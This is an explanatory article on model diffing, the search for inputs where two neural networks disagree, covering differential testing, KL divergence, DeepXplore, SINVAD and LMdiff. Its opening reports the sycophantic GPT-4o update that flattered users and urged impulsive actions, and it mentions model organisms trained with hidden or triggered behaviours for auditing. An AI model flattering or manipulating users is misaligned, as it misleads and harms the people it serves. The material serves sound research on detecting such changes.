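# Finding inputs on which two neural networks disagree, as a first step to locating their differences

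## What it means for two networks to disagree on an input

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading them. Two networks that do the same job can give the same output on almost every input anyone tries and still work differently inside. To learn how two such networks differ, researchers often look first for an input on which they give different outputs. This gives the researchers something definite to explain, and they then search both networks for the cause. This work is part of model diffing, the study of what differs between two models.

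People usually compare two networks when a new version of a model passes the same tests as the old one and they want to know what else has changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the tests missed an important change. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. None of the company's release evaluations tracked sycophancy,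 so the change did not show up in their scores.

An evaluation can only detect what its designers built it to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares the problem to reviewing a million-line program after an update. The programmer uses a "diff" tool to find the fifty lines that changed and reads only those. The post suggests that comparing the updated GPT-4o with its predecessor in a similar way might have flagged the sycophancy before release. That is a guess, since the post's experiments are all on smaller open models, but it fairly describes what people hope the method can do.

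The analogy with source code is imperfect because most lines of code stay the same from one version to the next, whereas further training can shift nearly all of a network's parameters by small amounts. It is hard to tell much about behaviour from a list of those shifts alone, so someone has to run both networks on an input to see a difference in what they do.

### Differential testing in ordinary software

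Software engineers have long compared programs this way. In differential testing, they run two or more systems that do the same job on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software*, drawing on his experience at the computer maker DIGITAL. He and his colleagues there used it to find bugs in C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions.

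The method avoids the oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour on an input from potentially incorrect behaviour. An "oracle" is whatever supplies the right answer, and random tests usually don't have one. A computer can generate millions of random C programs, but the tester needs to know the right result for each, and often the only way to find it is to work through by hand the same steps the machine will carry out.

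McKeeman used a second compiler in place of the oracle. The test system generated a program, gave it to several compilers, ran what they produced and compared the results. If the results matched, it discarded the test. If they differed, at least one compiler might have a bug, and a person needed to look only in that case. For example, one compiler rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1` as a syntax error, and another crashed on the number `1E1000`. The system also shortened each failing program before anyone looked at it, because a short program that still fails makes the fault much easier to locate. It repeatedly deleted a statement or replaced a constant with 1, checking each time that the failure was still there. This typically cut a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few, and took 10,000 or more compile operations.

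A disagreement does not show which system is wrong. Two C compilers may disagree and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. If two compilers share the same bug, they agree and the test is discarded. These limits matter little for one of McKeeman's uses, in which a company replaces an old compiler and wants the new one to duplicate its behaviour so as not to upset existing customers. Differential testing can flag every result that has changed, correct or not. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes the same arrangement at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input. This use is the closest to model diffing. The developers of GPT-4o did not need a correct answer to every possible question to notice that the new version answered differently.

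Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, review how differential testing carries over to neural networks. The lack of an oracle is, if anything, a bigger problem there, since nobody can write down the expected output for every possible photograph. They name two weaknesses of the method, that it cannot identify the faulty system and that it depends on a test set of sufficient quality. The first matters little to someone who only wants to know what changed. The second is more serious, as McKeeman's work on compilers shows. He graded his tests into seven levels, from random strings of characters up to programs that resemble real ones. Random characters rarely made a compiler execute anything beyond its lexer, the component that splits text into words and symbols, so any number of them could have missed a fault in the part that generates machine code. Interesting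 differences between compilers began to appear only at the fourth level, with programs that declared their variables and combined types correctly, because some of those would compile and run.

In general, no procedure can reliably find an input on which two programs differ. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that the problem is undecidable, which leaves heuristic searches that may miss differences. In theory, this limit doesn't apply to language models with a maximum input length, because they can receive only finitely many inputs, but in practice there are too many to try. These models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of just twenty tokens.

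Two usable compilers disagree on very few tests, so each disagreement deserves attention. Even so, McKeeman's system kept lengthening the list of bugs that engineers at DIGITAL had to fix, and the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare told them on a visit, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." The problem is worse for two language models, which disagree to some degree on almost every input, mostly in ways that are of no interest. Anthropic warns that a single comparison of two models' internals can turn up thousands of features that belong to only one of them, of which perhaps a small fraction bear on any risk.

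### Answers, distributions and activations

To say how far two language models disagree, one needs to know what they output. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell(u)}}$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

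Many comparisons are between a base model and a fine-tuned model, the same model before and after further training. A base model has learned to continue text by training on a large body of writing. To turn one into a chat model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own responses, grades them with a set of reward signals, and trains it to make higher-rated responses more likely. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue that these pairs are a good place to start because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, which should be easier to understand than a whole model.

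Two networks can disagree at three levels. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to measure how alike two networks are, distinguishes these levels for networks that classify inputs. The distinctions extend naturally to text.

Two networks can disagree by giving different answers, as when one classifier labels an image "shark" and the other labels it "washbasin". Two language models can differ in their most likely next token or in their written replies. Because the software usually picks tokens at random, one model can give two different replies to the same prompt, so a single pair of differing replies is weak evidence that the models differ.

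**Different output distributions.** Two models can share a most likely answer and still spread their probabilities differently. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Each option contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, with a weight equal to its probability under $P$. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take two options, with $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$. With natural logarithms, which give an answer in units of nats,

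$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

The two numbers differ because the probabilities used as weights differ. $Q$ assigns a probability of 0.5 to the option that $P$ assigns only 0.1.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first, so a KL figure for two models means little unless the reader knows the order. Suppose a base model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely token is the same, so comparing top tokens shows no difference, although the fine-tuned model will now produce the second token about one time in ten. The divergence is 0.367 nats with the fine-tuned model first and 0.100 nats with the base model first. The first order gives more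 weight to things the fine-tuned model has started to do, and the second gives more weight to things it has stopped doing.

Researchers can also compare logits instead of probabilities, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does to work out what a fine-tuned model has learned. Two networks can have different logits but the same probabilities, for example if every logit in one is 5 higher than in the other.

**Different activations behind the same output.** An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Two networks can have different activations but the same output, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, many networks use units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it doubles the unit's activation without changing the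 network's output.

Two networks can agree on an input for different reasons. One classifier might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water around them. They would agree on photographs of ships at sea and disagree only when someone tested them on a ship in dry dock.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if the outputs of two networks differ on an input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. This makes a disagreeing input useful for locating differences inside the networks. Networks can also produce the same output from different activations, as the ships example shows. Agreement on one set of inputs doesn't establish that two networks agree in general, because those inputs may have been easy, and networks tend to disagree more on inputs unlike the training data.

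Activations are also harder to compare than outputs. Each column of a classifier's output has a fixed meaning, such as the score for "shark", but the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and one network's activations may look like a rotated copy of another's. A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its base model because it started as a copy of it, and researchers often just subtract one model's activations from the other's. The difference can contain readable traces of narrow fine-tuning (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

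Raw activations are hard for people to interpret, so researchers often translate them first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features, or latents, from a large set. People can often tell what a latent responds to. Using a close relative of the SAE, Dumas and colleagues found a latent in a chat model that was strongly active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on the claim that it is in Paris. They also trained SAEs directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, so that the latents describe only what fine-tuning changed.

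### Two stages, and where the inputs come from

Linking differences in output to the networks' internals takes two stages. Researchers first look for inputs on which the networks disagree. A probe input is any input they feed to both networks to compare them, and a probe set is a collection of probe inputs. The second stage, localisation, is finding the layers, components, directions or features that cause the difference in output. One tool for this is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Dumas and colleagues describe a pipeline by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda that carries out both stages on a small scale. It picks out tokens where the KL divergence between the base and chat models is high, then finds the latents that most reduce that divergence when added to the base model.

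Probe inputs come from three main sources, the simplest of which is a fixed collection. For example, Kempf and colleagues gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, because it covers many topics without targeting any particular difference. A probe set serves as a reference corpus when it consists of ordinary text that researchers chose without knowing how the models differ.

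An optimiser can also generate inputs by altering an existing input step by step to increase the disagreement between the networks. DeepXplore generates images this way. Ahuja and colleagues credit it as the first use of differential testing on deep learning models.

The newest source of inputs is an agent, a language model that writes prompts, reads both networks' replies and chooses what to try next. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* argues that a fixed set of prompts may miss important differences, especially rare ones, and that an agent can search for them.

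To compare these sources fairly, researchers need a pair of models whose difference they already know, which ordinary model releases do not provide. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, and check whether a method finds that behaviour. Kempf and colleagues used one that gives risky financial advice and another that assumes, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Some behaviours appear only when the input meets a certain condition, called a trigger.

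Localisation can only explain disagreements found in the first stage. If McKeeman's tests had all been random characters, he could not have found a fault in code generation by shortening failing programs, however carefully he did it. Similarly, a behaviour with a trigger may leave the outputs unchanged on every prompt that lacks the trigger. It is still unclear whether a poor choice of probe inputs only slows researchers down or makes some internal differences impossible to find.

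## Image classifiers: gradient search for inputs that split them

The first methods that used an optimiser to generate probe inputs worked on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and assign a probability to each label on a fixed list. The main ones date from 2020 or earlier. Pictures suit this kind of search because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, so one can use calculus to find which small changes would push two networks' outputs apart. Prompts don't allow such small changes because a token can only be swapped for another token.

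An optimiser is useful here because good classifiers rarely disagree on ordinary test pictures. If two networks each label 99% of the test pictures correctly, they disagree on at most 2% of them, and those few may reveal little about how the networks differ.

### DeepXplore

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted to find mistakes in networks without paying people to label test data. Labelling can be hard even for experts. A security professional, for example, has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. So the researchers took several networks that do the same job and treated a disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong, much as McKeeman used a second compiler.

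The search starts from a seed, an unlabelled image to which all the networks give the same label $c$. The program picks one network at random, $F_j$, and alters the image to lower that network's probability for $c$ while keeping the other networks' probabilities for $c$ high. It does this by maximising

$$\text{obj}_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$ on image $x$. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on moving $F_j$ away from the label and less on holding the others in place.

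Pei and colleagues worried that this objective alone might keep producing versions of the same disagreement. They therefore added a term that rewards the image for activating neurons, the individual units of a network, that earlier test images had left inactive. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons $N$ that at least one image in the test set $T$ activates:

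$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

At each step the program chooses a neuron $n$ that is still inactive and adds its output, $f_n(x)$, to the objective:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

DeepXplore starts with a seed image that two networks label the same way, such as a picture of a red car that both label "car", and changes it by gradient ascent. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights, this method holds the weights fixed and calculates how the objective would change if each pixel became brighter. This gives the gradient $G$, with one number per pixel. The program adjusts $G$ to satisfy a realism constraint, multiplies it by a step size $s$, adds it to the image, and runs both networks on the result. If one network now gives a different label, such as "face",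 the program saves the image and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it takes another step.

Without constraints, the program could change every pixel independently and produce a picture that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues used three constraints for images:

- **Lighting.** All pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount, and the sign of the average of $G$ decides which.
- **A single obstruction.** Only pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something had covered part of the lens. The program can choose where the rectangle goes.
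- **Dirt.** Pixels may change only in several tiny patches, and they may only become darker.

The lighting constraint discards most of the information in the gradient. Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the program brightens all three, although darkening the second would have raised the objective. The constraint keeps the image looking like the original scene in different light. One of the driving networks correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

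The method also worked on data other than images. To keep Android apps working, the program could only add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with about 132,000 neurons in all. They ran everything on a laptop.

| Data | Networks | Disagreements found per network, from 2,000 seeds | Average time to the first disagreement, at the best step size | Average time to reach full neuron coverage |
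|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 827 to 1,968 | 0.19 s | 6.6 to 7.6 s |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 s | 42.7 to 45.3 s |
| Road scenes | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.5 s | 9.8 to 12.3 s |
| PDF files | Three malware detectors | 789 to 1,253 | 0.16 s | 23.2 to 31.1 s |
| Android apps | Three malware detectors | 2,000 | 7.65 s | 152.9 to 196.4 s |

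On the three image datasets, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate, so the times for full coverage make the method look a little better than it is.

### Networks that are almost the same

The three networks in each group had different architectures or configurations, so they disagreed on many inputs. Model diffing usually compares two versions of one network, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their search may fail when two networks have very similar decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible images where a network switches from one label to another.

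They measured this with LeNet-1, a digit classifier with only 52 neurons. They trained one copy on 60,000 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data, then trained slightly different variants and counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. The search took about 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found no disagreement within the 1,000-step limit. The search took about 70 steps when the variant had one extra filter per convolutional layer, and about 454 when training differed by five epochs.

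The objective helps explain why the search slows down. With two networks and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the value Pei and colleagues used for images, the disagreement term is $F_1(x)[c] - F_2(x)[c]$. If the networks are nearly identical, this difference is close to zero for every image, and so is its gradient in most places. Almost all of the search's gradient then comes from the coverage term, which has no particular connection with disagreement. A different $\lambda_1$ doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly pushes both networks' probabilities in the same direction.

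The search failed only for the pair whose training sets differed by one image. This is a concern for model diffing because a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, but most fine-tuning changes a model far more than one extra image would. The experiment is too small to show how much harder the search gets in large networks.

In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on correctly labelled digits and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network labelled 9 and the second labelled 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images and so traced the disagreement to its cause in the training data. But the researchers already knew which two digits to target. Someone who didn't would have had 90 ordered pairs to try. The 95.6% also doesn't account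 for any correctly labelled images that the method flagged by mistake.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage attracted more attention and criticism than the rest of DeepXplore. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage is useless for testing neural networks because almost any input runs every line. In their tests, ten random inputs executed all the code for each network but activated at most 34% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

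That percentage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. It averaged 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) calls neuron coverage coarse, citing experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons.

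Coverage also counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues motivate coverage with a classifier that mistakes a clown's face for a car, because test pictures rarely activate a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron together. But a picture of a red car would activate the "red" neuron and a picture of a pale face would activate the "nose" neuron, so the two pictures would cover both neurons without testing the combination.

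The evidence that the coverage term improved DeepXplore is weak. In three runs on MNIST, adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accepted fewer disagreements in return for a 7% to 30% increase in diversity, which they measured as the average distance between the generated images and their seeds. Outside its illustrations, the paper used only the lighting constraint for images, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, so a greater distance from the seed means only that the picture is brighter or darker.

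Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage as a goal in its own right. They added a term to two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. The term pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal activation, so that more of them cross the threshold. They generated 2,095 test suites from 100 images each and checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects.

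| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| Images look natural, by automatic scores | 1 | 44 |
| The network's answers spread evenly over the labels | 3 | 21 |

With more weight on coverage, the share of images that fooled the network fell from an average of 65% to 35%. The network's answers also became lopsided, because some labels come with higher coverage than others and raising coverage pushes images towards those labels.

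These experiments altered images to fool one network at a time, so they do not test DeepXplore's disagreement term, but they do suggest that this term was what made DeepXplore effective. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults people credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues found much the same when they retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided search. That search was also less effective than an ordinary gradient attack.

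Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage (NC) as the objective when generating tests, though they write, "We do not claim that NC is useless." In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed an alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower the NLC score. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. The original neuron coverage avoids both problems because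 a neuron still counts as covered after one test has activated it.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a test suite's coverage is distinct from its ability to reveal faults. A suite made up entirely of unusual cases might reveal many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour. This partly defends neuron coverage, because a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network need not predict how many of them will fool it. But for someone who wants inputs on which two networks disagree, coverage is useful only if it leads to disagreements that the search would otherwise miss.

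### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, made classifiers disagree for a different reason, to find out which one classifies images most like a person. Ordinary test images are poor evidence of this, because a network can match people's answers for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that recognised ships by the water around them. The paper's example is a network that tells pets from wild animals by the kind of camera that took the picture, and only images from outside the usual range would expose this shortcut.

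Golan and colleagues built on maximum differentiation competition, a method Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008 for comparing models that each give an image a single number, such as a score for how good it looks. As Golan and colleagues describe it, the method changes a source image to raise or lower one model's score while keeping the other's fixed, then swaps the models' roles. For example, it might produce two versions of a photograph that model A scores very differently and model B scores the same. B is wrong if people find one version clearly better, and A is wrong if they find the two equally good.

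Golan and colleagues extended this idea to classifiers, which give a probability for each of many labels. They also pushed both networks at once, in opposite directions, and searched the whole space of images instead of staying near a photograph. They call an image on which two networks give clearly different answers a controversial stimulus. For networks A and B and labels $y_a$ and $y_b$, its score is

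$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a|x),\; 1 - p_A(y_b|x),\; p_B(y_b|x),\; 1 - p_B(y_a|x)\,\}$$

If the labels are 7 and 3, the score is high only when A is confident that the image contains a 7 and no 3, while B is confident that it contains a 3 and no 7. Because the formula takes the smallest of the four numbers, high confidence from one network cannot make up for low confidence from the other. The formula needs all four because Golan and colleagues had each network score every digit separately, so a network could detect two digits in an image, or none.

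The search began with random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise a smoothed version of the score. One example took 373 steps. If the result scored below 0.85, the program tried again from new noise, up to five times. Images needed a score of at least 0.75 to count as controversial. One of the digit classifiers had no gradient formula the researchers could use, so for the digit experiment they estimated the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel and comparing the scores. With 784 pixels, each estimate takes 1,568 evaluations.

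Any human judgment of a controversial image counts against at least one network. If the person sees a 7 and no 3, B is wrong, and if they see a 3 and no 7, A is wrong. If they see both digits or neither, each network is wrong about one of the digits. The search can run without anyone knowing the correct label. It can also fail, because two networks that associate exactly the same images with 7 and with 3 have no controversial image for that pair of digits.

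For the main experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of networks, and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Participants rated how likely it was that each digit was present, and the researchers measured how well each network's probabilities matched the ratings. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a generative classifier, matched them best overall, ahead of the discriminative networks. A generative classifier learns what images of each digit look like and compares a new image with each description, whereas a discriminative classifier only learns to assign labels. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did.

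Images that split two discriminative networks usually looked meaningless to people, although each network confidently detected a digit in them. Adding non-digit images to one network's training did not prevent this. Images that split a discriminative network from a generative one almost always looked like digits, and people gave the same answer as the generative network.

On the 100 ordinary digits, however, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than ABS did. In a second experiment, with 60 participants and seven classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a discriminative network, VGG-16, was again the best match on ordinary images. JEM-20, which combines discriminative and generative training, was the best match across all the images, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than networks trained on adversarial examples.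 Which network appeared closest to human vision therefore depended on the images used to test them.

Golan and colleagues used a single trained network to represent each type of model, which they count as a limitation. Two networks of the same type can pick up different quirks in training, so a controversial image may result from a quirk instead of a difference between the types. This is less of a problem for model diffing, because a quirk that appears in only one version is itself a difference between the two versions.

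### SINVAD

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, criticised DeepXplore's images as unrealistic despite its constraints. If a network mislabels a photograph because someone has changed the pixels in one region, it is unclear whether the mistake matters or how to fix it, since the altered photograph is unlikely to occur in practice. They proposed restricting the search to plausible images.

SINVAD uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks trained together on a set of images. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The set of possible lists is the VAE's latent space, which is unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Most lists decode to something resembling the training images, while most random arrangements of pixels look like static, so SINVAD changes the list and uses the decoder to produce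 the pixels.

To check that this helped, Kang and colleagues ran the same search on pixels and in the latent space. Each search had to find an image that produced a chosen level of surprise, a measure of how far a network's activations are from those it had in training. Both succeeded, but the pixel search produced an image that looked like static, while the latent search produced one that looked like a digit.

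For differential testing, SINVAD starts from an image $i_0$ to which network $N'$ gives the label $c$, and looks for an image $i$ that makes this function as small as possible:

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = c \\ m\,|E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m = 2 + N_p(i)[c] - N'_p(i)[c]$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, and $N_p(i)[c]$ is the probability that $N$ gives to label $c$. The first line rejects any image that $N$ still labels $c$. The second favours images close to the original in the latent space. The factor $m$ has its minimum, 1, when $N$ gives $c$ a probability of 0 and $N'$ gives it a probability of 1. The formula favours images on which $N'$ keeps its label but doesn't require this, so an image on which both networks switch to the same new label could survive. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of lists, combines and slightly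 alters the best ones, and repeats. It needs only the networks' outputs, so it would also work on a network whose weights are unavailable.

Kang and colleagues tried gradient search on a nine-layer network and a VGG-19, using photographs of house numbers. They show a few images on which the networks disagree, and suggest that if many such images had grey backgrounds, we could infer that one of the networks has trouble with grey backgrounds. They did not do that analysis, and they describe the results as "far from conclusive".

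Two of their other experiments support the approach better. In one, they generated images close to a digit classifier's decision boundary and ran the classifier repeatedly while switching off random neurons, which in effect creates many slightly different networks. The predictions varied much more than on ordinary test images, with a score of 0.75 against 0.14. This suggests that images near a boundary could help distinguish nearly identical networks, which was the hardest case for DeepXplore.

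In the other, they trained a series of classifiers, each with more of its training 0s and 1s mislabelled as each other. They counted how often SINVAD could turn one digit into an image that the classifier took for the other. As the mislabelling increased, this success rate rose well before the error rate on the standard test set did.

### What each search favours

DeepXplore stops as soon as the labels differ, which favours borderline images. Suppose network A gives an image a probability of 0.99 for 7 and 0.01 for 3, while B gives it 0.48 for 7 and 0.52 for 3. DeepXplore would save the image. Golan and colleagues' program would keep adjusting it, because the image's controversiality score is only 0.52, until B also gave its label a high probability. Very small differences almost anywhere in a network can change the label of a borderline image. A disagreement in which both networks are confident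 is rarer but probably points to a more substantial difference, which makes it a better starting point for locating the differences. If a fine-tuned classifier has barely changed, though, borderline disagreements may be the only kind.

Searching for two specific labels also takes more computation as the number of labels grows. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs, but ImageNet's 1,000 labels make 999,000 for every pair of networks. Golan and colleagues suggest trying only a sample of them. DeepXplore avoids this problem by accepting any second label other than the original, so it can't target a rare confusion between two particular labels unless someone specifies them.

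A search that starts from a photograph and changes only its lighting can show how two networks handle familiar scenes in unfamiliar light, but it cannot find disagreements that depend on an object's shape. Starting from noise removes that restriction, but when both networks are discriminative, the search tends to produce patterns that no one would photograph. The starting point mattered less for Golan and colleagues' question, because ABS kept its advantage when they started from real digits instead of noise.

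SINVAD tends to generate images that resemble its VAE's training data, which makes the disagreements easier for people to interpret but limits what the search can reach. If one of two classifiers had learned to change its answer whenever a small coloured square appeared in the corner, and the VAE's training images contained no such square, the decoder would be unlikely to generate one. DeepXplore might find that trigger, because its movable-rectangle constraint allows a small patch of the image to change into something that looks out of place.

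## Base and chat models: the tokens where their predictions differ most

Any page of text contains many places where two language models disagree, whereas finding a picture on which two good classifiers disagree takes a search. Researchers can run both language models on existing text and see where their next-token predictions differ most, without using gradients or changing the text.

Given the sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn," both models predict the second token from "The", the third from "The ship", and so on. A model computes all these predictions in one pass, because each depends only on the tokens before it. Every prefix of a text (everything up to a given position) is therefore a probe input, and a 500-token reply supplies about 500 of them. At each position, the researchers measure how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are, then rank the positions by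 that distance.

Comparing predictions token by token requires giving both models the same prefix. If each generated its own reply, the replies would diverge at the first token where the models' outputs differed, and later tokens could no longer be compared position by position. A fork token is a position where the models' predictions differ sharply, causing their continuations to diverge. The models must also split text into the same tokens, as a base model and its fine-tuned version nearly always do.

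### LMdiff

*LMdiff* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) describes an early tool for this kind of scan. The tool runs two models over a whole corpus, scores every snippet by how much the models differ on it, and shows the user the 50 highest-scoring snippets for each measure of difference. The user can then open a snippet and see the difference token by token.

Strobelt and colleagues left KL divergence out of the interface because they found the numbers too hard to interpret. They used simpler measures, most of which concern the token that actually comes next in the text. Two of these are the difference in the probability that the two models give this token and the difference in its rank, where rank 1 is the model's most likely token. Using the tool to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, they found a general-knowledge question whose correct answer GPT-2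 ranked third and DistilGPT-2 ranked 466th.

A drop from rank 1 to rank 5 usually matters more than a drop from 44 to 60, so the tool can also treat every rank below 50th as 50th. This only partly solves the problem, because the drop from 44 to 60 still counts as 6 places, more than the 4 places between ranks 1 and 5.

Measures based on the actual next token can miss a disagreement about the alternatives. Suppose the text continues with "writers" and both models give that word a probability of 0.4, but one gives most of the rest to "artists" and the other to "editors". These measures would show no difference, although the models would often write different sentences. KL divergence takes the alternatives into account. Another of LMdiff's measures does so more roughly, by counting how many of the models' ten most likely tokens differ.

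The scan also turned up real differences that hardly anybody would want to explain. On a corpus of biomedical text, some of the snippets that best separated GPT-2 from a version fine-tuned on scientific papers were repetitive, nonsensical strings of characters, which the original GPT-2 predicted much better. Strobelt and colleagues present the tool as a source of hypotheses, which need separate statistical tests.

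### What changes when a base model becomes a chat model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used a scan to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a base model already has the knowledge it needs to answer questions and that chat training mainly teaches it the format and style of an assistant.

They gave the chat model a question and let it write a reply by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They then went through the reply one position at a time, asking the base model for its own prediction given the same question and the reply so far. The base model's rank for the token that the chat model had chosen decided how they classified the position:

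- **Unshifted:** the base model also ranks the token first.
- **Marginal:** the base model ranks it second or third.
- **Shifted:** the base model ranks it fourth or lower.

For example, the chat model began a reply about Superman's creators by calling them "two American comic book". For the next token, it gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third, at 13%. The position counts as marginal, although "artists" was more than three times as likely under the chat model. Ranks are easier to read than KL divergence, but they don't show how much a probability changed.

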